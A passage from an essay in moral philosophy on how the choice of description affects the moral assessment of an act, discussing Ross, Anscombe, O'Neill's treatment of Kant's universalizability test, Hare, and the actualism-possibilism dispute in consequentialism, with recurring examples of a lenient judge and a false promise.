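| She withheld deserved punishment | A harsher penalty that his theft deserves | Justice as desert |
| She spared him | The harsher sentences she could have passed | Mercy, if she acted from compassion |
| She treated him more lightly than others | The seven or eight years that other thieves got | Equal treatment |

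A speaker who chooses one of these descriptions also chooses a comparison, and with it a value. The five years are the same in every row, but they seem generous compared with ten years and unremarkable compared with the statutory minimum.

Some of these descriptions seem to exclude each other, but whether they do depends on a theory of desert. If the thief deserves exactly seven years, the judge who gave him five withheld deserved punishment and did not give him what he deserved. If his desert is disjunctive, so that he deserves either five years or ten, both descriptions are true. She gave him a punishment he deserved, five years, and withheld another he deserved, ten. She did not withhold *the* punishment he deserved, because no single punishment was the deserved one. A critic who says that she withheld deserved punishment may be relying on this ambiguity, since the stronger claim, that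 she withheld *the* punishment he deserved, is the one that sounds like an accusation.

### Ross: keep all the descriptions

Perhaps we can consider the true descriptions of an act together instead of choosing among them. W. D. Ross (1930) takes this view in *The Right and the Good*, where he holds that several of them bear on whether the act is right. He calls an act a prima facie duty if it is of a kind that would make it our actual duty if it were not also of some other morally significant kind. Keeping a promise and relieving distress are two such kinds. Someone who breaks a trivial appointment to help the victims of an accident does what he ought to do. The broken promise still counts against his act, but helping the victims counts for more.

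Ross lists justice and beneficence among our duties. By justice he means preventing or correcting a distribution of happiness that does not match people's merits. If a thief deserves seven years in prison, giving him five tends to be wrong because it departs from what he merits, and tends to be right because it improves another person's condition, which is beneficence. Both descriptions are true, so we cannot decide between them by asking which one is true.

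"Merciful" does not fit into this scheme as a single item, because it describes both what the judge did and why she did it. On Markosian's schema, an act without compassion isn't merciful. Ross holds that we have a duty to do certain acts, but not to do them from certain motives, and he chose the word "beneficence" over "benevolence" to make that plain. For him, the shorter time in prison therefore bears on whether the judge acted rightly, while her compassion bears only on whether her act was morally good.

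Ross argues that a triangle with two equal sides must have two equal angles, whatever else is true of it, but no act is actually right merely because it falls under some general description. He writes that an act's rightness "depends on its whole nature and not on any element in it". We can be certain that keeping a promise tends to be right, but we have only a more or less probable opinion about whether a particular act is right on the whole. Ross compares this to judging a poem, which may be beautiful in some respects and not in others. We can't calculate how beautiful it is on the whole from how beautiful it is in each respect.

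### Which aspects count, and how many times

With Ross's theory, we no longer have to find the one description that shows what the judge "really" did, and we can say that she was unjust without denying that she was lenient. But "whole nature" is too broad, as he acknowledges in a footnote. An act brings about many things that make no difference to whether it is right, such as the ink the judge's pen left on a sheet of paper. Ross nevertheless warns that we may not dismiss any element without considering it first. We need some way of telling which elements matter, and Ross offers reflection. He holds that a mature person who thinks about promise-keeping will find it self-evident that promises matter.

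It is less clear whether Ross's theory requires equal treatment. His duty of justice concerns merit. Suppose that the thief deserved five years and got five, while others who deserved five got eight. The court wronged the others, but this thief's sentence matches his merit, and nothing on Ross's list of duties counts against it. Someone who thinks that treating him more lightly was itself a wrong must add a duty of equal treatment to the list, which Ross allows. His theory leaves its user to decide whether there is such a duty, and so whether "she treated one thief more lightly than others" is a relevant description.

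It is also easy to make the mistake of counting one consideration twice. Ross traces the duty not to lie to an implicit promise that we make by entering into conversation. If Ross is right, "he lied" and "he broke an implicit promise" are both true of a liar, but they are not two separate objections. Ross also thinks the duty to obey the law combines gratitude for what the state has done for us, an implicit promise made by living under its laws, and the good that laws do. Anyone who credits the judge with applying the law, and then again with keeping her word and serving the public, has probably credited her with the same thing more than once.

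Ross says that each prima facie duty rests on a definite circumstance, such as a past promise or a past wrong. This suggests a remedy he doesn't spell out, which is to count the circumstances rather than the descriptions. We can test whether two descriptions rest on the same circumstance by trying to imagine a case in which one is true and the other false. By this test, falling short of desert and treating offenders unequally are different circumstances. If every thief deserved seven years and got five, each sentence would fall short of desert, but all would be equal. If this thief deserved five years and got five, while equally guilty thieves got eight, his treatment would be unequal but deserved.

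The test is useful but not sufficient, because two features that can occur separately may not both matter when they occur together. One might hold that unequal sentences are objectionable only because at least one of the offenders must have got something other than he deserved. The inequality would then be a sign of that wrong and shouldn't be counted as a second one. Hestevold's view of desert rules this out, because it allows two thieves to get different sentences and both get what they deserve.

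Ross gives no numerical weights, but invented ones show that the verdict can depend on whether unequal treatment is counted separately from giving the thief less than the thief deserves. In this example, the judge is choosing between five years and seven, the thief deserves seven, and similar thieves got seven. Both sentences apply the law, so that description gives no reason to prefer either. If two fewer years in prison count 3 in favour of the shorter sentence, and giving less than the thief deserves counts 2 against it, the judge should give five years. If unequal treatment counts a further 2 against five years, she should give seven. The facts of the case and the first two weights are the same in both calculations.

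So Ross mostly moves the problem of choosing a description rather than removing it, but his version is easier to work with. If we had to pick one description, we would choose either "just" or "merciful" and stop discussing the other. When we keep both, we have to say what each adds, and another person can find and correct a mistake such as counting the law three times.

### Redescription as persuasion

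People also choose descriptions to influence what others think. Renaissance writers on rhetoric used the term paradiastole for redescribing a vice as a virtue. The historian Quentin Skinner (2018), in *Rhetorical Redescription and its Uses in Shakespeare*, finds the earliest English definitions in two handbooks, Henry Peacham's *Garden of Eloquence* (1577) and George Puttenham's *Arte of English Poesie* (1589). Peacham describes it as a way of excusing our own vices, or those of people we defend, by a "mannerly interpretation". He places it next to meiosis, or understatement, and calls the two close relatives. According to Palti (2024), in *The Problem of Conceptual Change*, paradiastole became both a subject of Skinner's research and a tool in it, because he sees conceptual change as a change in how people value the things their words describe.

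Peacham's definition assumes that the thing excused really is a vice, but the parties often disagree about whether it is. If the judge's friends call her sentence merciful and her critics call it weak, neither side need be deceiving anyone. They may know the same facts, including her state of mind, and disagree about whether compassion was a good enough reason for five years.

Markosian imagines a judge called Brown who takes a bribe to pass the lightest lawful sentence, repents, gives the money to charity, and then passes that sentence anyway out of compassion. He regards this as mercy, though an anonymous reader of his article felt strongly that it was not. Suppose instead that Brown had never repented and had passed the sentence because she was paid to. "She showed him mercy" would be false, because compassion did not move her. "She applied the law" would arguably still be true of the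 sentence itself, which is within the lawful range, but it would conceal the bribe and so deceive anyone who heard nothing else.

When we learn about the bribe, we should withdraw the false description, "merciful", but we can keep the concealing one, "within the law", if we also mention the bribe. For the original judge, we have nothing to withdraw or disclose once we have said that she gave five years, out of compassion, when others got seven or eight. People who hear all of this may still judge her differently because they disagree about how much each consideration matters.

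In chapter 17 of *The Prince*, written in 1513, Machiavelli says that people considered Cesare Borgia cruel, but that this cruelty united the Romagna, a region of northern Italy, and brought it peace. The Florentines, wanting to avoid a reputation for cruelty, let factional fighting destroy the town of Pistoia. Machiavelli concludes that Borgia was much more merciful than the Florentines. He argues that a prince's executions hurt only particular people, whereas the disorder that follows from too much leniency hurts a whole community.

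The argument changes who receives the mercy. "Cruel" describes what Borgia did to the people he punished, and "merciful" describes the effect of his rule on everyone else. Both could be true, just as a judge can protect an offender's future victims by sentencing him severely. But sparing the townspeople was not mercy towards those whom Borgia executed. Markosian similarly says that treating someone more mildly for the sake of a third party may be mercy to the third party, but not to the person treated.

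It is doubtful whether Borgia was merciful even to the townspeople. On Markosian's schema, he was merciful only if he acted out of compassion for them and the executions were permissible. If they were impermissible, he was in Carla's position, killing some people for the benefit of others. Machiavelli's argument needs neither condition. Skinner, in *A machiavellista fejedelem erényei*, a study of the virtues of Machiavelli's prince, finds that Machiavelli treats virtues such as justice and mercy partly as instruments, which a prince should practise as long as they help him keep his state. If "merciful" means only that a policy led to less suffering than the alternative, Machiavelli may be right about Borgia, depending on what would have happened in the Romagna without him. Machiavelli does not hide the cruelty, since his argument depends on it. But a reader can agree that Borgia's policy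 led to less suffering and still reject the word "merciful". Someone who hears only that Borgia was more merciful than the Florentines will not guess that the evidence includes his executions.

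## Which description of an act belongs in a universal principle?

A speaker can call Borgia merciful or cruel, whichever suits his purpose. Immanuel Kant's ethics seems to offer some protection against this. Kant holds that before acting we should ask whether everyone could act on our principle, and calling a lie "tact" does not change what would happen if everyone lied. But we can test a principle only after putting it into words, and those words include a description of the act.

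### Anscombe's objection

Anscombe objected in *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958) that Kant's rule is "useless without stipulations as to what shall count as a relevant description". In her view, Kant condemned lying so strictly that he never considered whether the relevant description of a particular lie might also mention the circumstances in which someone told it. She made the same objection to Mill's utilitarian principles.

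Anscombe gives a reason to doubt that we could remedy this by writing every relevant circumstance into the principle. If a customer orders potatoes, and the grocer delivers them and sends a bill, the customer normally owes him money. Exceptional circumstances can make a difference (perhaps the two of them are acting in a film), but we can explain what counts as exceptional only by giving a few examples. Whatever special context we allow for, someone can imagine a further one that changes its significance. Anscombe is discussing when a description such as "owes" is true, not which principle to test, but her point seems to apply to principles too.

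Onora O'Neill made the objection more exact in *The problem of relevant act descriptions*, a chapter of her book *Acting on Principle* (1975). An act falls under every principle that contains at least one true description of the agent and at least one true description of the act, so we can't simply test one principle and give the act the same verdict. We can describe the judge who gave the thief five years in three ways (a judge, a public official, a person who pities the thief) and what she did in four (applied the law, passed a five-year sentence, spared the thief, treated him more lightly than others). Pairing one description of her with one of her act already yields twelve principles. Each of the twelve also covers many other acts. O'Neill therefore says that principles and acts stand in a many-many correspondence.

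A test of principles is enough to judge an act only if every principle that covers the act passes or every one fails. O'Neill considers this unusual. In all other cases, we need a method for selecting a single relevant description, made up of one description of the agent and one of the act. She calls finding this method the problem of relevant descriptions. In her view, any theory that sets a condition on principles and is meant to guide action faces this problem.

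### One false promise, three maxims

In the next chapter, *A solution to the problem of relevant descriptions*, O'Neill concentrates on Kant's Formula of Universal Law, which tells us to act only on a maxim that we can at the same time will as a universal law. A maxim is the principle on which an agent acts, stating what he will do, in what circumstances and for what end. O'Neill chose this formula over Kant's others partly because it is so formal that, if it fails, we should at least be able to show that precisely.

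Suppose Tom needs £500. He borrows it from his neighbour Ann and promises to repay her on Friday, although he knows that he won't be able to. We can set out Kant's test in four steps:

1. State Tom's maxim.
2. Imagine a world in which everyone acts on that maxim whenever its circumstances arise, and people know this.
3. Ask whether Tom could still act on the maxim in that world. If he couldn't, there is a contradiction in conception.
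4. If he could, ask whether he can will that world consistently with whatever else he must will as a rational agent. If he can't, there is a contradiction in the will.

The usual maxim is "When I need money, I will borrow it by promising to repay, though I know I can't." At step 2, everyone who is short of money makes such promises, and lenders know it. At step 3, Ann doesn't believe Tom, so he can't get the money by promising. The maxim fails at this step, so step 4 isn't needed.

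Suppose that Tom's birthday is 29 February and his mother plays the cello. He proposes the maxim "When I need money, and my birthday is 29 February, and my mother plays the cello, I will borrow it by promising to repay, though I know I can't." This describes his situation and his act just as accurately. At step 2, a handful of people make false promises. At step 3, lenders go on trusting borrowers, and Ann, who doesn't know Tom's birthday, lends him the money. At step 4, the chance that one of these people will cheat Tom is tiny, so he can will this world without much difficulty, and the maxim passes. He still deceives Ann, but the verdict at steps 3 and 4 didn't depend on what happens to her.

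To get a false promise through the test, Tom needs details that are rare and that the lender can't see. If he had written his red hair into the maxim instead, lenders in the imagined world might have learned to refuse people with red hair, and the maxim would have failed at step 3.

We can also go wrong by leaving details out. "I will say what I don't believe whenever it helps me to get what I want" is also true of Tom. At step 2, everyone does this, and at step 3, nobody relies on what a person says if he stands to gain by it, so Tom gets no money. The maxim fails, as we might want. But it also covers a woman who hides her plans for a friend's surprise party by telling him she is busy on Saturday, and a card player who bluffs about her hand. If an act is wrong whenever its maxim fails, both have acted wrongly. Yet "I will bluff when I play cards" passes, since players already expect each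 other to bluff. A more general maxim doesn't always lead to a harsher verdict, either. "When I need money, I will ask a neighbour for it" is also true of Tom, and it passes because it leaves out the lie.

We can usually add rare and hidden details to a wrong act's maxim so that it passes the universalizability test, and we can often remove details from an innocent act's maxim so that it fails. This works for many kinds of act, so the principles covering an act are very unlikely to all get the same result.

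In *Introduction to the second edition*, O'Neill notes that critics since Hegel have accused Kant's ethics both of being so empty that it prescribes nothing and of prescribing rigidly without regard to circumstances. She points out that these charges are incompatible. Critics may make both because each is a natural complaint about a different way of describing acts. Kant's test is rigid if we must always describe a lie simply as a lie, and empty if we may describe it however we like.

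### The maxim the agent acts on

O'Neill's own solution in 1975 was that Kant's test already determines which description to use, because it applies to the principle on which the agent acts or proposes to act. Tom can't clear himself with the birthday maxim, because he would have made the same promise if he had been born in March. Even if we can invent a maxim for him that passes the test, it is irrelevant unless it is the one he is acting on.

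This deals well with deliberate cheating, but people can be wrong about their own maxims. Suppose Tom half persuades himself that some money will turn up by Friday. He would report his maxim as "I will borrow when I need money and expect to be able to repay", which passes the test. O'Neill could say that he is really acting on a different maxim, one that includes the knowledge he is hiding from himself. That may be true, but then Tom can't use the test to decide what to do, because he doesn't know which maxim he is acting on.

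Sincere people with a narrow view of their situation are a harder case. A judge might give the minimum sentence to thieves who show remorse, without noticing that she recognises remorse only in people who talk the way she does. She is honest with herself about her maxim, "I will give the minimum to remorseful thieves", and it probably passes the universalisation test. But the remorseful thieves she sentenced to eight years still have good reason to complain.

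O'Neill accepted this consequence. According to Timmons (1997), in *Decision Procedures, Moral Criteria, and the Problem of Relevant Descriptions*, O'Neill separates contexts of action, in which an agent is working out what to do, from contexts of assessment, in which we look at the act from an idealised standpoint. An agent who has carefully examined her maxim can do no more to ensure that she acts permissibly. On this reading, Kant tells us how to decide rightly (which Timmons calls subjective rightness), not whether our acts are right (objective rightness).

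This is a considerable retreat. Milkman (1979), in *The Problem of Relevant Descriptions*, a doctoral thesis, objects that O'Neill treats a theoretical problem as a practical one. He wants to know how to tell which true descriptions of an act are morally relevant, and he thinks the agent's maxim is a poor guide because agents include irrelevant things in their maxims and miss relevant ones. He allows that her answer might work in a theory of moral worth, which assesses the agent rather than the act, but he thinks the problem of relevant descriptions was never serious there. He seems to be right, since if we want to know what sort of person Tom is, it is natural to look at the principle he acted on.

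Timmons finds a further difficulty in O'Neill's advice that agents should guard against ignorance, bias and self-deception when they form their maxims. Nobody would tell Tom to find out what his nerve cells are doing as he makes his promise, but he should find out whether he can repay the loan. To say which kind of ignorance he must remove, O'Neill needs the account of relevance that she hoped to do without.

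In a later essay, O'Neill treated maxims as fairly general underlying intentions that guide the more specific intentions people form in particular cases. On this view, a birthday is even less likely to belong in Tom's maxim. Timmons replies that underlying intentions also vary in generality, and that it isn't clear how to find the right level. For example, "I will deceive people when I need money" and "I will look after myself first" might both underlie Tom's promise.

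### Rules learned before the test

Barbara Herman, another Kantian, argues that people need some moral understanding of their acts before they can test a maxim. In *The Practice of Moral Judgment* (1993), she says this understanding takes the form of "rules of moral salience", which children acquire as they grow up. The rules alert people to features that may need a moral justification, but don't impose duties. Someone brought up in the ordinary way will notice that he is about to deceive a neighbour, and will include this in his maxim without wondering whether to include irrelevant details.

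Herman's account describes how most people manage in practice, and it explains why the problem of relevant descriptions rarely troubles people outside philosophy. But a child can learn bad rules as easily as good ones. The judge who hears remorse only in certain accents presumably learned to do so from the people who raised her. O'Neill (2004), in *Modern moral philosophy and the problem of relevant descriptions*, asks what shows that the rules pick out the morally relevant descriptions. If nothing does, what counts as relevant will vary with upbringing. Herman agrees that the rules need a foundation and looks for it in Kant's moral law. O'Neill suspects that this leaves Herman torn between two views of the rules. If they only supply descriptions for the test, they need support from somewhere else, and if they have moral authority of their own, it is unclear how much is left for the test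 to decide.

The same essay argues that Anscombe faces the problem too. Her absolute prohibitions, such as the one on killing the innocent as a means, also apply to an act only under a description, so O'Neill asks why the problem should be fatal to Kant but harmless to everyone else. In *Intention*, Anscombe suggested looking for the description that would immediately come to mind if we were reporting the act to someone who couldn't see it. O'Neill replies that several might come to mind, or the wrong one. She concludes that the problem, if it is one, affects every approach to ethics except a radical particularism that claims to judge acts without descriptions.

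### Using humanity to select the features

Timmons thinks Kant had a solution that interpreters overlooked because they were so interested in the Formula of Universal Law. Another of Kant's formulas requires us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, never merely as a means but always also as an end. Timmons takes "humanity" to mean our capacity to set ends and act on reasons, together with the parts of human nature that support it. On his interpretation, this formula states what makes acts right or wrong, while the Formula of Universal Law is mainly a procedure for finding out whether they are.

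A maxim should therefore mention every feature of the act that bears on humanity, and nothing else. Kant's later *Metaphysics of Morals* identifies some of these features in its discussion of duties, including those concerning lying, servility, avarice, ingratitude and malice. By manipulating Ann, Tom's promise interferes with her choice about what to do with her money, so the lie belongs in his maxim. His birthday doesn't affect anyone's capacity to choose, so it must be removed, and without it the maxim fails at step 3 as before.

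Timmons's proposal also helps with maxims that are too general. An example is the lie that saves a life, told this time to a would-be murderer who asks where his victim is. Describing the act as a lie and describing it as saving a life both bear on humanity, so the maxim must include both descriptions. It becomes to lie to a would-be murderer about where an innocent person is, in order to save that person. Timmons says that this maxim can presumably be universalized, but that is less obvious than he suggests. If everyone lied to would-be murderers and the murderers knew it, a murderer would believe the answer only if he thought he had hidden his purpose. Otherwise the lie would no longer save anyone. Even with all the relevant features in the maxim, the verdict at step 3 can depend on what the murderer thinks other people know about him.

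A more basic worry is that the Formula of Universal Law now serves no purpose. If we already know that Tom's promise is wrong because it manipulates Ann, we don't need to imagine a world full of false promises. Milkman had already argued that adding any criterion of relevance to Kant's test would make universalizing either unworkable or redundant. Timmons replies that people like to make exceptions for themselves, and that universalizing forces them to step back from their own wishes. He adds that it may also help when there are grounds on both sides, as in the murderer case. Both answers make the test useful, but as a check on a judgement that rests mainly on other considerations.

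Timmons considers whether his solution is circular. He agrees that the maxims have moral content before the test begins, but denies that this is a fault, because he thinks no substantial account of relevance can be morally neutral. He quotes the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare, who wrote that when we decide which features are morally relevant, "we are already in the moral business". This seems correct, but it means that people who disagree about what respect for humanity requires will also disagree about what to put in a maxim.

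The proposal readily excludes the ink on the paper and the day of the week from the description of the judge's five-year sentence, but it is less clear whether "treated one thief more lightly than others" belongs there. Two Kantians might both appeal to humanity and still disagree. One might say that the judge used nobody as a means when she was kind to this thief, and the other might answer that she failed to respect the other thieves as his equals.

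### What "universal" means

The replies so far all assume that a principle is universal if and only if it holds for every instance of the type of act it mentions. On that view, "false promises are wrong" has to hold for every false promise, so we must find a type whose instances all deserve the same verdict before we apply Kant's formula. To find one, we look for a separate moral sensibility, an ability to notice what matters in a situation. Once we have described that sensibility well enough to rely on it, the formula looks superfluous.

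A Kantian could avoid this problem by giving up the assumption and treating the formula itself as the account of moral sensibility. On this view, seeing a false promise as a way of making an exception of oneself is already seeing what matters about it, so we don't have to notice the relevant features before we universalize. This would explain why the other replies alternate between giving too little guidance and too much. But the Kantian would then need to explain what makes a principle universal, other than its holding for all its instances, and how someone using the formula in this way could discover that she had missed something, as the judge has with the thieves whose remorse she doesn't hear.

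### Judging an act and deciding what to do

O'Neill later changed the question in her essay collection *From Principles to Practice* (2018), which starts from the contrast between knowledge, which aims to fit the world, and action, which aims to change it. When we judge something that already exists, such as a bird or a hand of cards, we look for a description that fits it. A critic discussing the judge's sentence is in this position, because the act exists and already has all its descriptions. But while the judge was still deciding, there was no act to describe, and her task was to find a way of acting that would satisfy her principles.

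The problem looks easier from this point of view. The judge can look for a sentence that both applies the law and treats like cases alike, instead of choosing between them, and seven years might do. Tom can tell Ann that he probably won't be able to repay her by Friday and let her decide. O'Neill thinks that good judgement takes several considerations into account at once, including practical constraints, and that we will never have an algorithm for it. In *Anscombe on the Philosophy of Psychology as Propaedeutic to Moral Philosophy*, Cremaschi argues that Anscombe's own work on relevant descriptions supports a similar view. He thinks she gives judgement a central role and so rediscovers Kantian ethics without noticing.

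The distinction helps a person who is deciding what to do, because she no longer needs to find the one correct description of an act she hasn't yet performed. However, she still has to know which principles to satisfy. If it never occurs to the judge that other thieves matter, she won't look for a sentence that treats thieves alike. She must also describe her situation, and she may think of different principles if she describes the thief as "a remorseful young man" rather than "the fourth thief this month". O'Neill noticed a similar difficulty as a graduate student, when she concluded that decision theorists were wrong to assume that we can list all of an agent's options. People also have to judge acts after the event, including their own.

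### Singer and Hare

Before turning to Kant, O'Neill looked for an answer in philosophers who made universality the mark of a moral principle without relying on his theory, but they did not convince her. One was Marcus Singer, whose *Generalization in Ethics* (1961) examined the familiar argument that nobody ought to do something if the consequences of everyone's doing it would be undesirable.

Whether the argument applies depends on how we describe the act. If everyone became a judge, nobody would grow food, yet it isn't wrong to become a judge. Singer excluded such cases by pointing out that it would also be undesirable if nobody became one. He also excluded arguments that would work equally well if we replaced an arbitrary detail in the description with any other. If everyone ate at six o'clock, nobody would be left to do essential work at six, but the same is true of any other hour, so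 the argument would forbid eating altogether.

These restrictions rule out some descriptions that are too general. Tom's birthday raises the opposite problem of a description that is too specific, because little harm would follow if everyone born on 29 February to a cellist made false promises. Singer could reasonably reply that other people have equally odd facts about themselves, so if Tom's fact excuses him, anyone may make false promises. But if Tom had said that he needed the money for his daughter's medicine, we wouldn't dismiss his excuse as arbitrary just because other parents of sick children could use it too. We treat the two excuses differently because we already think that sickness matters and birthdays don't.

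In Hare's version, someone who says "I ought to do this" prescribes the act and is committed to prescribing it for anyone in a relevantly similar situation. This commitment doesn't depend on what would happen if many people did the same. LeMasters goes through Hare's main example in *Hare on Universalizability*. A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors imprison their debtors. If B says that he ought to imprison A, he must either accept that C ought to imprison him or withdraw his judgement about A.

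B will look for a difference between the two cases. Hare allows only differences that can be stated without referring to particular individuals, and then asks B to imagine an identical case with the roles reversed. This works well against Tom. If he says his birthday excuses him, he must imagine being the lender, deceived by someone whose birthday it is. It doesn't help him that such people are rare, since one imagined case is enough.

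Hare therefore handles overly specific maxims better than Kant's formula does, but his account makes relevance depend on what the speaker is willing to accept. Suppose a man is so devoted to the principle of imprisoning debtors that he would go to prison for it himself. Hare calls him a fanatic, and he can treat unpaid debt as decisive and remain consistent. Hare (1963) did not claim otherwise; in *Freedom and reason*, he presents universalizability as a thesis of logic and says that nothing substantially moral follows from it.

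According to LeMasters, Don Locke thought in *The Trivializability of Universalizability* (1968) that Hare's thesis might amount only to the claim that "cases are alike, morally or in any other respect, unless they are different". Locke discussed Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student in wartime France who must choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Suppose the student says, "I ought to go, but if you are in my situation and sincerely believe that you ought to stay, then you ought to stay." He seems to be refusing to universalize, but he satisfies Hare's requirement because he treats a person's sincere belief as a relevant difference. If that is allowed, two people can nearly always reach opposite verdicts on the same facts without being inconsistent.

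Alan Gewirth replied in *The non-trivializability of universalizability* that reasons that seem to apply to only one person don't really do so. Some are comparative and apply to others in proportion. For example, the neediest applicant's need is a reason to help him, and a lesser need is a weaker reason to help someone else. Others cite a unique property that resembles properties other people have. Only Tom was born at his exact time and place, but everyone was born at some time and place. People can therefore still be compared when a reason cites a unique fact, but Gewirth's reply leaves open which resemblances are relevant.

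Rabinowicz presents the difficulty as a dilemma. If "similar" means alike in every respect, the principle that similar things have similar moral characteristics is trivial, because no two things are exactly alike, according to Leibniz's identity of indiscernibles. If it means alike in the relevant respects, the principle is unclear until someone explains relevance. Rabinowicz claims to have a version that avoids both problems without mentioning relevance. Hare's reversal of roles suggests one way to attempt this. It compares an actual case with an imagined copy in which different people occupy the same positions, and it isn't trivial because Tom can fail it.

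But the judge's critics are comparing her thief with the men who got seven and eight years, not with an imagined copy, and those men differ from him in many ways. Perhaps one stole a little more and another had a previous conviction. Before anyone can accuse the judge of inconsistency, they have to decide whether those differences matter.

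## Does judging acts by their consequences avoid the choice?

A consequentialist may think the judge can skip this decision. On the simplest version of the theory, an act is right if no alternative has a better outcome. The judge can compare the outcomes of giving this thief five years and giving him seven without first deciding whether he is relevantly like the men who got longer sentences.

### The same total wherever the act ends

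The accordion effect lets us say either that Peter opened a door and this caused Paul's death, or that he killed Paul. Suppose that opening the door does good worth 1 and the death is a loss of 100. The total is −99 on either description. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, it is now standard to take an act's outcome to include everything that would be the case if the agent performed it. Moving the line between the act and its results therefore doesn't change the total, so a consequentialist cannot give that line any moral weight. It also makes no difference whether Peter performed one act or five.

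The doctoral dissertation *Consequences and Privileged Act Descriptions* (1985) challenges this picture, arguing that we ascribe a consequence to an act only under a description that explains the consequence. In ordinary circumstances, nobody would say that Mary became a widow as a consequence of John tensing his finger. We would have to describe him as firing a gun at her husband. This seems right about how people explain events, but the consequentialist can count Mary's loss without trying to explain it, as long as she would still have a husband if John had kept his finger still.

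A more serious difficulty is that some views of what makes an outcome bad depend on how acts are described. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, counted only pleasure and pain, which we can add up without knowing whether anyone broke a promise. But some consequentialists hold that a broken promise makes an outcome worse in itself, so they need to know which acts break promises. Someone who thinks unequal sentences are bad in themselves must again decide whether the thieves were alike. The argument from the total therefore works best for Bentham's version, and even Bentham has to say what the alternatives to an act are.

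### Bergström's problem

In the 1960s, the Swedish philosopher Lars Bergström noticed that it isn't obvious which alternative acts a consequentialist should compare. The problem became better known through an argument by Hector-Neri Castañeda. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) illustrates it with a teacher in a hot classroom beside a noisy corridor. The best thing he can do is open the window and shut the door. If he ought to do both, he ought to do each. But under utilitarianism, he ought to do an act only if it is better than every alternative, and opening the window and shutting the door can't each be better than the other. Castañeda concluded that utilitarianism is self-contradictory.

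Bergström replied that these two acts aren't alternatives, because the teacher can do both. Alternatives must exclude each other. *Binary act consequentialism* (Gustafsson 2024) explains that they must also cover everything the agent can do, since otherwise we might leave out the best act.

Many sets of options meet both conditions. Portmore (2016), in *Maximalism vs. Omnism about Permissibility*, gives the example of a person with a bag of cookies. The best thing she can do is open it and eat just one, but if she opened it she would eat them all and be sick. If her options are to open the bag or leave it closed, she should leave it closed. If they are to open it and eat one, to open it and eat more, or to leave it closed, she should open it and eat one. The facts are the same in both cases. Only the description has changed, with "open the bag" replaced by two more specific options, yet the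 verdict on opening it has apparently changed too.

### Professor Procrastinate

Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter gave the problem its most familiar form in *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986), adapting a case of Holly Smith's. A journal invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person to review it and has the time. If he accepted, he could write the review, but he would keep putting it off and the book would go unreviewed. Suppose the outcome is worth 10 if he accepts and writes the review, 5 if he declines and the journal finds someone less suitable, and 0 if he accepts and doesn't write it.

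Jackson and Pargetter defend actualism, the view that an option is as good as what would in fact happen if the agent took it. The answer then depends on which options we compare:

| Options compared | Their values on actualism | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Accept; decline | 0; 5 | He ought to decline |
| Accept and write; decline; accept and not write | 10; 5; 0 | He ought to accept and write |

According to possibilism, we should judge an act by what the agent could do. Procrastinate ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course open to him. A possibilist therefore values accepting at 10, the value of the best way of doing it. Gustafsson points out that on this view the choice between sets of options makes no difference. Accepting beats declining by 10 to 5 when we describe his options generally, and accepting and writing beats declining by the same margin when we describe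 them specifically. Possibilism thus solves Bergström's problem, but does so by ignoring the fact that Procrastinate won't write.

Actualists think this fact is too important to ignore. Suppose a young author will keep her job if whoever accepts the review writes it, and lose her job otherwise. If Procrastinate accepts, as possibilism requires, he won't write it and she will lose her job. A friend who knew his habits would surely advise him to decline. Christopher Woodard adds a case in which only the agent's own interests are at stake. Smith would gain most by buying a plane ticket and flying, but she is afraid of flying and wouldn't board the plane. It is hard to believe that this has no bearing on whether she should buy the ticket.

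Possibilists reply that advice can be good without being true. Fred Feldman imagines a child who always does the opposite of what we tell him, when hundreds of lives depend on his turning right. We should tell him to turn left, although he ought to turn right. Possibilists can also say that Procrastinate has an unconditional duty to accept and write, as well as a conditional duty to decline, given that he won't write. But the professor has to answer the journal this morning, and if he accepts because of his unconditional duty, he will then fail to write, which is the worst outcome.

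The main argument for possibilism is that actualism lets people escape duties by having bad characters. Under actualism, a conscientious professor would have to accept, while Procrastinate ought to decline merely because he is lazy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a murderer who could easily kill nobody, but who will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. Actualism has the repugnant implication that he ought to kill one today.

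Possibilism can be too lenient as well. Andy can give money to charity tomorrow whether he spends tonight playing video games or reading the philosopher Peter Singer on poverty, but he will give it only if he reads Singer. Since either evening can be part of the best course open to him, possibilism permits the video games.

### Two duties that exclude each other

Actualism appears to give Procrastinate a duty to decline and a duty to accept and write, and he can't fulfil both. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), a blog post, quotes Jackson and Pargetter's answer. They say he ought to decline only because he wouldn't write if he accepted. If he did accept and write, he would have had no duty to decline, so he can act in a way that leaves no duty unfulfilled.

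Jackson and Pargetter say that Procrastinate ought to accept and write, but also that he ought not to accept. This answer is ingenious, but it requires them to reject a natural inference, because most people would conclude from the first claim that he ought to accept.

They also need a rule for choosing which options to compare, and their rule depends on the question. If we ask whether someone ought to do a particular act, we should compare it with what he would do instead. If we ask what he ought to do at a certain time, we should compare all the most specific acts he could do then. The first half of this rule gives strange results. Suppose a man can go to work, gamble at home or kill someone at home, in descending order of value, and he would kill someone if he didn't gamble. Gambling is better than killing, so the rule implies that he ought to gamble, even though he could go to work.

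Another post on the same blog, *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), suggests that this part of the dispute is merely verbal. Everyone agrees that the man should gamble rather than kill, and that he should go to work. The only disagreement is over which of these the English question "Ought he to gamble?" is about. This is persuasive about the gambler, but it doesn't settle how to value Procrastinate's acceptance, which the post treats as a real disagreement and decides in favour of actualism.

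Gustafsson goes further than most and defends comparing every voluntary act only with not doing it. He traces this view to Bentham, who remarked that "get drunk" and "not stay sober" describe the same act. Whether an act counts as doing or not doing something therefore depends on the description, but the two things being compared are the same either way. Erik Carlson objects that a moral theory should be able to guide someone who knows all the relevant facts, and that nobody can follow instructions to do two incompatible things. Gustafsson replies that an agent in this position can work out that only the best combination of acts would leave him having done nothing wrong. If he knows that he won't choose it, the fault is his and the guidance is still sound. This may be right, but the guidance is no use to an agent who is certain that he won't follow it.

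### Only fully specific options

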